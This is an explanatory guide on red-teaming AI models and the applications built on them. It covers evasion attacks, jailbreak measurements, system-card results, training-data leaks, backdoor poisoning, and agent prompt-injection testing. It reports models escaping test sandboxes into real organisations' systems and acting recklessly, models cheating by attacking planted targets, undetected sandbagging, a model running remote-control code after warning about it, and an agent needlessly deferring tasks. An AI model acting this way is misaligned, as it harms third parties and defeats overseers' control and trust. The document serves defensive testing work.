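Some interfaces give testers more than black-box access, which shows only outputs, but less than white-box access, which includes the weights. These interfaces also return scores, such as the probability the model assigned to each token. Software searching for an attack can use the scores to tell whether its last change helped, even when the attack still failed.

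A successful attack is more worrying when it needed less access. If a tester can get a salary figure through the chat window, so can an employee. If the tester needed the model's weights, the company has to consider whether an attacker could get them, or could reuse the finished attack without them. A week of failed attacks through the chat window may only mean that the tester ran out of ideas, so failures are more reassuring when the tester had more access.

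The AI Exchange illustrates this with a system that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The testers skip attacks that use the weights, since an attacker is very unlikely to steal them. They then search using only the system's outputs and find no altered image that is both practical to produce and harmful. But the threat model includes a machine-learning expert with several days to spare, so they also train a surrogate, their own model for the same task, on a database of horse pictures. They use their full access to the surrogate to prepare altered images. Some of these also fool the real system, one with unacceptable consequences, so the system fails, though it would have passed if the testers had relied on its outputs alone.

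If the company assistant runs on a model with published weights, a test that uses those weights is realistic because an attacker can download them too. A company that rents a closed model usually can't run that test and has to rely on whatever testing the developer has done.

### Matching the live product

A result applies only to the configuration that the testers attacked, so the AI Exchange says that configuration should match the live product. Otherwise, the results can overstate or understate the risk, because a newer model may refuse requests that the old one accepted, or accept requests that it refused. With the email tool switched off, testers can't find out whether a planted document can make the application send email. If they log in as an administrator, the retriever will correctly return every file in the company, and they won't learn which files it withholds from other users.

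Testers should send attacks through the application's own interface, so that its filters apply, and planted text should enter by the same path as a supplier's document. Planting text this way may require a special test interface. Tests of single components, such as the retriever, are a deliberate exception.

Model developers make another exception when they measure what a new model could do in a cyberattack. They reduce its safeguards for the test, because they would learn little about its abilities if it refused to try. The result therefore describes the model, not the product that customers will get. The test also runs with less protection than the released product has.

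### Isolating the test

A faithful copy of the company assistant can do real damage, because it has a working email tool and the testers are trying to make it misuse that tool. To prevent this, the company can connect the copy to a mail server that accepts messages but doesn't deliver them, fill the salary files with invented figures, and issue passwords that work only inside the test. The copy then has the same tools and permissions as the live assistant, but misusing them does no real damage.

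In 2026 several developers learned that the isolation of their test environments had failed. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation had got out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they were running with reduced safeguards and also compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure.

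The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. That is rare, at about one run in 23,500, but developers run these tests many thousands of times. The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. They had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected, and neither company knew. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

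In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation, which had treated the incidents mainly as operational failures because the models kept saying that everything around them was simulated. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When it recreated the situation with an exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Test planners therefore can't count on a model to stop when it leaves the exercise.

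The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, as was then its standard practice. The model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access by default. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases outside cybersecurity tests in which models took actions they should not have taken on real websites, with minimal impact.

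### The precautions that followed

In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, then resumed them after asking testers to commit to a set of practices:

- The test runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only connection out is to the model itself, and testers check this before every evaluation.
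- Before the real runs begin, the model tries to find weaknesses in the sandbox under close human supervision.
- Testers confirm that the exercise has a solution, because agents facing a broken task tend to look for other ways to complete it.
- Every prompt states which targets and actions are in scope. It tells the model not to access the internet, instead of claiming that it has no access.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes out of scope.

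The rule about wording comes from the July incidents, in which a false statement in the prompt gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated. When Anthropic ran its monitors on the old transcripts, those that block actions in real time reliably detected the behaviour. But a type that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because, based on that reasoning, it also classified the environment as simulated.

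OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for any work that runs model-written code, and a network designed so that compromising one part does not give access to the internet. OpenAI is also building automated attacks to test these boundaries continuously. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff who can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes should pause the work. An agent can do a lot in an hour, so Anthropic's new classifier, which blocks suspicious actions before they run, looks like the safer design if it is accurate enough. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it watches.

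Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that by October OpenAI had decided to stop its most advanced models from reaching the internet during training. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, OpenAI still starts with sandboxes during research but adds close monitoring once staff begin to use a model. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), it added the monitoring because the Hugging Face incident had shown that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

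Anthropic does not ask customers who use its safeguarded models to follow its rules for outside testers. The dummy mail server and invented salaries are probably enough for the company testing its assistant. But if the company uses an AI agent to generate the attacks, it should also check the agent's network access before each run and tell the agent which systems it may interact with.

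## Testing the model on its own

A tester can attack a model before anyone has built an application around it. The definition of success depends on the kind of model. A predictive model returns a label or a number, such as whether a photograph shows a stop sign, and the attacker wants that output to be wrong. A generative model produces text or images, and the attacker usually wants output that the developer has tried to prevent. Testers have worked on predictive models for longer and can define success more exactly for them.

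### How far an input may change

In an evasion test, the tester alters an input until the model gets it wrong. The alteration needs a limit, because if the tester replaces a photo of a horse with one of a cow, the classifier is right to answer "cow". The OWASP AI Exchange therefore starts with a perturbation limit, a limit on how far an altered input may differ from a normal one. It depends partly on what would get past the system's anomaly detection and any person checking the inputs.

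To express the limit in numbers, the tester treats a photograph as the list of numbers that a computer stores for it, three per pixel, each from 0 to 255. If x is the original and δ is the list of changes, the altered photograph is x + δ. There are three common ways to measure the size of δ:

- L0 is how many of the numbers changed.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).
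- L∞ is the largest single change.

The tester picks one measure and a maximum value for it, ε. The choice of measure matters a lot. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and the tester could give the whole picture a faint tint or put a bright speck in one corner:

| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tint: every number shifts by 2 | 150,528 | 776 | 2 |
| Speck: 20 pixels shift by 100 in each colour | 60 | 775 | 100 |

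L2 barely distinguishes the two, although a person would probably notice only the speck. An L∞ limit of 8 would allow the tint and rule out the speck, and an L0 limit of 1,000 would do the reverse. The AI Exchange also suggests measures of perceptual similarity. One, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, depends only on the average squared change, so it is about 42 decibels for both pictures. Another, structural similarity, compares pictures patch by patch and is closer to what people notice.

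### Searching within the limit

The tester then looks for the change that makes the model as wrong as possible without exceeding the limit:

maximise loss(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, y is the correct answer, loss measures how wrong the output is, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change under the chosen measure. The AI Exchange describes four ways to search:

- In a perfect-knowledge attack, the tester has the model's weights. A standard method, projected gradient descent, calculates which small change to each number would increase the error, makes those changes, trims any that exceed the limit, and repeats.
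- In a zero-knowledge attack, the software sees only outputs. It tries a change, checks whether the result got worse for the model, and adapts.
- In a transfer attack, the tester runs the perfect-knowledge search on a surrogate model and tries the results on the real one.
- In a heuristic attack, the tester uses knowledge of the task, for example by checking whether the model takes a red balloon on a pavement for a stop sign.

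Testers can stop as soon as one method finds a feasible input that would do unacceptable harm, since the model has then failed. They should try changes spread across the whole input and changes confined to one area. The limit on the size of a change can be looser or absent when it is confined to one area, as with a sticker on a road sign, which does not have to be invisible.

The significance of a wrong answer depends on whether an attacker could realistically cause it and how much harm it would do. In the horse-age example, the search on the estimator itself found wrong answers, but most came from images that an attacker could not realistically have supplied, and the rest were harmless. If a dealer used such an estimator to set prices, an error of a few months would cost little, but passing off a 20-year-old horse as a six-year-old could cost the buyer thousands.

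Whether an attack is feasible depends heavily on how the system collects its inputs. Someone who uploads an image file controls every pixel, but someone standing in front of a low-resolution camera can't make such precise changes, and lighting and noise may spoil the changes they do make. Where feasibility is uncertain, the AI Exchange recommends a separate test, which also checks whether the system can limit or stop an attacker's search for a working input, for example by restricting how many queries each user can send. Passing still leaves some risk, because the testing tools mostly implement published attacks and may not cover a new one.

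### Jailbreaks, and how long they take to find

Text prompts have no equivalent of ε. A jailbreak can look nothing like an ordinary question and still work, so testers measure what the attack got out of the model and how much effort it took.

The main concern is universal jailbreaks, which work across many different harmful requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compares one to a recipe that consistently produces accurate, harmful information over the many exchanges a harmful project requires. The institute's staff pose as attackers and try to get past developers' safeguards. These usually include filters as well as the model's own refusals, so most of the institute's results describe the two together.

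The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. The answers it extracted were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The effort required to jailbreak a system had risen sharply in some cases. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, in another released six months later. With these jailbreaks, the first system complied with 98% of harmful requests and the second with 89%.

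This comparison covers only two systems, which the institute does not name. The 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, so some of the gap may reflect one developer's failure to fix it. Biological misuse is also among the subjects that developers defend most heavily. For one model, the institute's experts needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests but only 10 minutes for requests of another kind. They needed 20 minutes for an open-weight model.

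More capable models were not reliably harder to attack either. The AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found capability explained only about 10% of the variation (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers put into their defences, so a company can't assume that the newest model is the safest.

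As of May 2026, the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Claude and Gemini, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, some within hours. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's account of OpenAI's published results, adds that these jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks and did not seem to make the model less skilled. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated those particular attacks. It also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU to search for universal jailbreaks automatically, but even searching on that scale evidently doesn't make outside experts redundant.

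In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the estimates vary more than a hundredfold between models. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000. This is compatible with the institute's success against GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had already mitigated the attacks the institute reported, and FAR.AI's figure covers only the attacks it ran.

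Estimates of expert time may also become outdated quickly. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### A developer's results: GPT-6 Astra

When developers release a model they usually publish a system card, which describes their tests and the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect it in live use. For one of these, attacker models wrote a fixed set of prompts designed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. The scores are the percentage of attacks for which each model refused to give unsafe help:

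| Subject | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 97.3 |
| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 98.2 |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3 | 21.6 | 94.7 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 98.3 |
| Cyber | 57.0 | 59.0 | 91.5 |

The table overstates the improvement, partly because the attackers had designed the prompts to beat the older models. Astra also had an advantage because OpenAI had trained it against automated attackers. To check that Astra could resist more than the kinds of attack it was trained on, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data. About one cyber prompt in twelve still got past Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats these refusals as one layer of defence, backed by classifiers and later detection of abuse.

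In another test, the attackers read each answer and changed their approach over several turns. A model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the allowed attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

For indirect prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of OpenAI's automated attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, used 1,810 attacks collected from its public competitions and allowed up to 15 attempts per scenario. The estimated attack success rate was 8.5% against Astra, this time with safeguards on, compared with 27.0% against its predecessor. The two results are not directly comparable because the attacks were different, but a model that resists nearly all single attempts can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

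OpenAI also tested the model and safeguards together. It let its automated attackers see the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which real attackers can't see. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, not counting the attackers' own computing. It found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations for them.

Four private red-teaming firms could see which layer had blocked each attempt, but found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak had to make the model give forbidden help and leave it able to do the work. The second criterion is sensible because some jailbreaks might make a model compliant but less competent.

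SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested a version of Astra with safeguards on. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it answered 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. Anthropic accepted a similar trade-off for Claude Fable 5.1. It found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but the model's classifiers still block some harmless requests.

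The Astra card also covers what the model does without a malicious user. OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted targets in the test equipment around them. Attacking those targets would amount to cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra attacked them in none. Yet on 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks target software that other people later install. OpenAI had already warned that its test covered only two planted services and might not predict behaviour elsewhere.

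### What the model could do if it stopped refusing

Developers can measure how much a model could help an attacker by testing a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual tendency to refuse, with their filters switched off.

High scores on such tests can be misleading. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because the flaws were already public. In one exercise, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI then built a test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor.

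Irregular, an outside laboratory, had Astra attack real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges but none of the seven hardest, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. OpenAI concluded from the evidence as a whole that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which requires OpenAI's strictest safeguards.

Test designers can also give away answers by accident. OpenAI retired a biology test in which models had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The models were not supposed to know how many were correct, but some earlier versions of Astra worked it out from a setting whose name included "single_true".

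A low score can also mislead, because a model may be sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than it can. Astra avoided detection when OpenAI told it to sandbag. As of December 2025, the AI Security Institute had no evidence of models trying to sandbag without being told to. Still, a low capability score is weaker evidence than a high score on questions the model hasn't seen, because a model can fail on purpose but can't succeed at something beyond its ability.

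### Scoring the request and the response

In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. A port scanner finds the open doors on a network, which helps both the people who want to close them and the people who want to get in. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, describe how Scale AI, a company that sells testing to AI developers, deals with this. Its graders give every conversation two scores:

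1. The first is for what the user asked for. Graders decide this from the prompt alone, because a harmless answer can make a bad request look innocent, and a dangerous answer can make an innocent request look bad.
2. The second is for how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm. Someone who gets an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while someone who gets working code only has to aim it.

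The two scores together determine how serious the finding is. If a model produces a working scanner, the finding is medium when the user wanted to check their own code and critical when the user had named a target. Graders score the whole conversation, so an attacker gains nothing by splitting a job into innocent-looking parts. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 prompts written by people. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting the model to cooperate. A language model judged the responses and counted one as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an open-weight model, produced violations on 44% of prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

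The gap is too large for a few misjudged answers to change the conclusion. But each prompt was a single message, so the test could not catch a model that gives help piece by piece across several messages. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models the way attackers use them, as coding agents that write and run programs, and having experts judge what they build. The headline percentages also don't show how many legitimate requests the best two models refused.

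### Leaked training data

Models can memorise parts of their training text, including private details. The AI Exchange treats this as another target for prompt-injection testing. Testers list the sensitive data the model might output, such as phone numbers or the keys that programs use to log in to services, and try to extract it.

It helps to test the model without any documents attached, because the tester then knows that a leaked phone number did not come from those documents. However, language models also invent convincing phone numbers. To tell a leak from an invention, the tester has to check the number against the training data, which usually only the developer has. A developer can prepare by adding unique made-up strings to the training data and later checking whether the model reproduces them. A company that further trains a rented or downloaded model on its own documents should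 also run these tests, since the model may have memorised salaries from them.

An attacker may be able to work out whether a particular record was in a predictive model's training data, which is called membership inference. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source collection of attacks and defences, includes tests for membership inference.

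### Checking where a model came from

A company that downloads a model should check the file before loading it. Some files use Python's pickle format, which stores instructions that Python follows to rebuild the model when it loads the file. An attacker can add instructions that steal passwords or install malware. A scanner reads the instructions without running them and flags any that loading a model shouldn't require, such as starting another program. Scanners can miss unfamiliar attacks, so it is safer to use a format like safetensors, which holds only the weights and a description of their layout. The company should also inspect any scripts that come with the model.

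A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, can confirm that the download matches what the developer published, but not that the published version is harmless. A file scanner can't confirm that the model is harmless either, because a backdoor learned in training is part of the weights and looks like any other set of numbers.

In October 2025, a study by the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, suggested that planting a backdoor by poisoning training data may be easier than people had believed. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, and added documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest model had trained on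 more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Attackers may therefore need a roughly fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the training data. However, gibberish is a mild form of sabotage, and the study left open whether the same holds for much larger models or more complicated hidden behaviour.

A tester who knows the trigger phrase can demonstrate such a backdoor with one prompt, but an unknown trigger is much harder to find. If the trigger is an exact sequence of three tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁵ possibilities, and trying them all at a million prompts a second would take about 32 years. Performance validation will probably miss the backdoor too. Behavioural tests can therefore reveal a backdoor but can't rule one out, so it matters who trained the model and how carefully they controlled the data.

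### What the buyer can use

Model-level results are most useful for choosing between models, provided the buyer picks the relevant results. The company with the HR assistant should care about indirect prompt injection, because suppliers' documents will reach the model, but it has little reason to care how Astra handles virology.

The company also has to check which protections come with the interface it pays for, because the same model can have different protections on different interfaces. OpenAI monitors Astra for unauthorised actions on several of its services, but not on Chat Completions, one of its interfaces for developers. On another interface, the monitor can raise an alert but can't pause the conversation for some kinds of request.

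Customers cannot always repeat a developer's tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, notes that some headline results depend on internal test frameworks, large computing budgets or configurations unavailable through the public interfaces. It says similar practices are common across the industry, and credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about model comparisons and about test questions that had leaked into training data.

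A company that uses an open-weight model has to supply its own filters, and anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals. Some developers instead leave dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute found that this worked well for open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it.

Even an excellent model-level result leaves the company's own documents and permissions untested.

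## Testing the application built around the model

Two products can run on the same model and have quite different weaknesses, because each builder decides what the model can read, what it can do and whose permissions it uses. If an attacker plants a document containing instructions to send the company's invoices to a stranger, an assistant with an email tool might send them, while a chatbot with no tools can at worst write a strange answer.

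*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists other places where private data can leak, including the model's weights, the prompt, the document index, logs, memory and tool outputs, and notes that each needs its own protection. A model trained not to recite what it has memorised can still expose private data if it draws on an index that anyone can search. Strict permissions on that index don't protect a password that a developer has pasted into the system prompt. A test of the whole product may show that a salary has leaked without showing where it came from, so testers also attack each component separately.

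### Retrieval

Before the assistant can answer anything, ordinary software has to open every file on the shared drive and extract its text. The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to send malformed, oversized and hostile files through every route into the index. The test fails if a file crashes the indexing or makes the server run the attacker's code. Programs that read PDFs, Office files and scans can have the same flaws as other software. These include path traversal, in which a crafted file name makes a program read or write outside its own folder, and server-side request forgery, which Microsoft's testers found in the video application.

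To test access rights, testers query the index directly with the credentials of several employees. They compare the passages each person gets back with the files that person can open on the shared drive. If a junior employee's results include a passage from the chief executive's contract, the retriever has failed whatever the model does next, because it has returned text the employee isn't allowed to read. That text is now in the prompt, and perhaps in the logs and the conversation history.

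The salary then stays hidden from the employee only if the model leaves it out of its answer, which varies from one run to the next. A model that withholds the figure 99 times in 100 will still reveal it about ten times in a thousand questions. A tester who looked only at final answers might also miss the broken permission until the company switched to a model that withheld the figure less often.

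Permissions that are correct during a test can later become outdated, so testers delete one document, restrict another, and check that both changes reach the index and any cache of recent results. They also consider what an attacker could do with a stolen copy of the index. The attacker may be able to reconstruct some of the original text from the embeddings, which are lists of numbers, so the AI Exchange recommends that testers try to reconstruct it themselves.

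To test for indirect prompt injection, the tester puts a document on the shared drive as a supplier would and lets the real software index it. The tester then checks whether a realistic question retrieves the planted passage and whether the model follows the instructions in it. Pasting the passage straight into the prompt would not test retrieval. Some of the planted text should go into documents that match the question poorly, because many systems re-rank their search results and can bring up unexpected passages.

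Planted text can do harm without giving the model any instructions. Someone who can edit the wiki could change a supplier's bank details, and the assistant would repeat the false ones. Testers make such edits with the access a real attacker would have and measure how much the answers change. They also forge a document's author or date to find out whether the system gives the document more weight when it seems to come from, say, the head of HR.

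### Agents and their tools

Once the assistant can act, testers have more to attack. The AI Exchange divides a penetration test of an agent into four layers. Applied to a product like the company assistant, they look like this:

| Layer | What testers try | What counts as failure | Ordinary flaws found there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Diverting the model from the employee's task to the attacker's | The model sets out to do the attacker's task | Few, since this layer is mostly the model |
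| Tool execution | Calling tools without authority, or changing the details of a permitted call | A forbidden call goes through | Missing permission checks, SQL injection |
| Infrastructure | Stealing keys, getting past access controls, altering logs | The attacker gains access, or the agent can hide what it did | Poor isolation, exposed passwords |
| Communication between agents | Changing messages or impersonating another agent | An agent acts on a forged message | Missing checks on a sender's identity |

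The fourth layer matters only when a product has several agents, for instance one that reads documents and another that sends email. Testers take over the first agent and see whether it can get the second to do something the first has no permission to do.

Testers should attack permission checks without going through the model. To send an email, the model produces a short structured request with a recipient, a subject and a body. A tester can write such a request by hand and send it straight to the permission check, using the account of an employee who may not email outsiders. The check should refuse every time. If the tester went through the model instead, a hundred failed attacks might mean only that the model never produced the request and the check never ran. Testing directly also exposes controls that exist only as a sentence in the system prompt, because the forbidden request then goes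 through.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two commercial products that IBM Research tested in 2025. One let customers design their own agents and tools. Its debugging page ran a customer's tool with whatever values the customer typed, without involving the model, so the model could not block unsafe values. The model offered little protection even when it was involved. When testers asked it for code that would give them remote control of the machine, it produced a warning that the code might be unsafe, then wrote and ran the code.

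The other product was an assistant that fixed bugs in code stored on GitHub. It could run only commands on an approved list, but some of those commands had little-known features that could start other programs. Anyone allowed to file a bug report could use these features to run code on the company's servers if a developer then asked the assistant to look at the report. From there, the testers could connect to an outside machine and reach stored copies of other projects. The company's monitoring did not flag any of this because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

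Two products are a small sample, but both had gone through formal review, and Eykholt and colleagues still found mostly familiar flaws. Web flaws can also affect the pages where people set up agents. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* reports one that could have let an attacker create an agent inside a victim's organisation.

Ordinary software flaws can become more serious when combined with prompt injection. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, tested ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two conventional vulnerabilities and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. The team then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the full sequence worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker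 control the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Separate teams testing the software and the model could easily have dismissed their halves of this attack.

### Memory and long conversations

Some assistants keep notes between conversations, such as an employee's job title or how she likes her summaries. If an attacker gets an instruction into those notes, the application will add it to later prompts without any further attack. Testers plant an instruction in one conversation, then start a new one to see whether it still has an effect. They also check whether one employee's notes turn up in another's conversations. Ordinary storage can cause the same kind of leak. On the agent-building platform, Eykholt and colleagues found that data from earlier sessions remained in later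 ones, where another customer might have read it.

An attacker can approach a forbidden request in small steps over one long conversation. According to the AI Exchange, a restriction that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth or later. Length alone can also cause problems, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An application that runs out of room may drop or shorten the oldest part of the conversation. Testers fill the window and check whether the assistant still follows its original rules.

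Testers should also cause failures in the middle of a task, for example by having a tool return an error. An agent that has paid an invoice but failed to record the payment might pay it again.

### Human approval

Many agents ask a person for approval before doing something risky, so testing this step partly means testing the person. The AI Exchange suggests trying false urgency, confusing explanations and approval fatigue, the tendency to keep clicking "yes" after many harmless requests. For example, a tester might have the assistant ask an employee for permission to send thirty routine emails, one of them to an outside address. The step has failed if she approves that email but would have stopped it had she seen it on its own.

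Users can't make sound approval decisions when they see less than the model does. The GitHub assistant began work when a developer tagged a bug report, and the team that built it treated the tag as consent to anything the assistant then did. But a bug report can contain text that the model reads and the web page doesn't display. Eykholt and colleagues hid instructions in such text and concluded that user approval is not a reliable security boundary. Approval probably works better when the application asks for it just before the action and shows the action itself, including the recipient's address and any attachments.

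### What other software does with the answer

A browser or database may act on the model's answer instead of treating it only as text. If the application inserts an answer containing a script into a web page unchanged, the browser will run the script. This old flaw is called cross-site scripting. If the model writes database queries, a planted instruction can lead to SQL injection. The image links that NVIDIA's team kept finding are another example.

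Testers can check how the application displays answers without using the model, as with permission checks. They write a hostile answer and pass it directly to the display code. The test fails if any of the text runs as code or makes the browser contact an outside server. They then need a second test, through the model, to find out whether an attacker could get it to produce such an answer. A failure in the first test is worth fixing whatever the second one shows, because the next model may be easier to manipulate.

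### The nine-step prompt-injection test

The AI Exchange has a procedure for testing prompt injection across all these parts:

1. Collect known attacks that are relevant to the system.
2. Tailor them to the product.
3. Pair each attack with a way to detect success, and automate both.
4. If the system reads untrusted data, send attacks by that route too.
5. Vary the attacks, for example by rewording them.
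6. Run the test several times.
7. Work out how much harm each successful attack would do.
8. Decide whether the system passes.
9. Repeat the test regularly, with updated attacks and detectors.

The pairing in step 3 matters most for agents, because an agent can do what the attacker wants and then give the employee a normal answer. If a planted document contains an instruction to email a file, the detector should check the dummy mail server for the message.

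If an attack works only as originally written, or only after rewording, the result of step 5 gives the tester some indication of how much effort an attacker needs. The AI Exchange gives this little weight when the possible harm is severe, because tools that reword attacks automatically are easy to get. The extra effort would mainly rule out people who are just playing around.

### AgentDojo and the government's hijacking tests

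Researchers call an indirect injection that takes over an agent "agent hijacking". *AgentDojo* (2024), from researchers at ETH Zurich, introduced the best-known public test for it, with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. In each security test case, the agent has a legitimate task and comes across text that tries to give it a different one.

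A program then checks the final state of the simulation, such as whether money has moved, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains, AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary user request, because an agent that can't do the task at all might otherwise look secure.

In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* showed how much the measured hijacking rate depended on the choice of attacks. The strongest of AgentDojo's standard attacks hijacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed attacks for that model using some of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and tested them on others. The success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in the bank, travel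 and Slack settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about the product.

CAISI then tested five attacker tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every task had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, 25 attempts would almost certainly have brought the average close to 100%, so the agent must have resisted some tasks fairly consistently. A single average doesn't show this, or how much more harmful a ransom demand is than a stray email.

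Researchers still use AgentDojo in late 2026, but its original attacks are now much less effective. The version that *SecOPD* (2026) used has 949 combinations of user task and attacker task. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that the standard attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no added defence. With a filter in place it never succeeded, so a vendor who reported only that result could truthfully claim an attack success rate of zero. But new attacks, generated automatically to get past the filter, succeeded in 8.2% of cases overall and 13.2% in the banking tasks.

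A low score can also mean that the agent is doing very little, so AgentDojo also reports how many legitimate tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every attack under the default instructions, but the records showed that it often put off financial actions when the request left out details. The researchers had to tell it to act without asking for clarification before they could test it properly.

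Some newer research uses a second benchmark alongside AgentDojo, as *Heads of Security* (2026) does with AgentDyn. According to *StepGuard* (2026), AgentDyn has longer tasks and includes helpful outside instructions, so an agent can't pass by ignoring all outside instructions. This is closer to office work, where a colleague's document may contain legitimate instructions for filing an expense claim.

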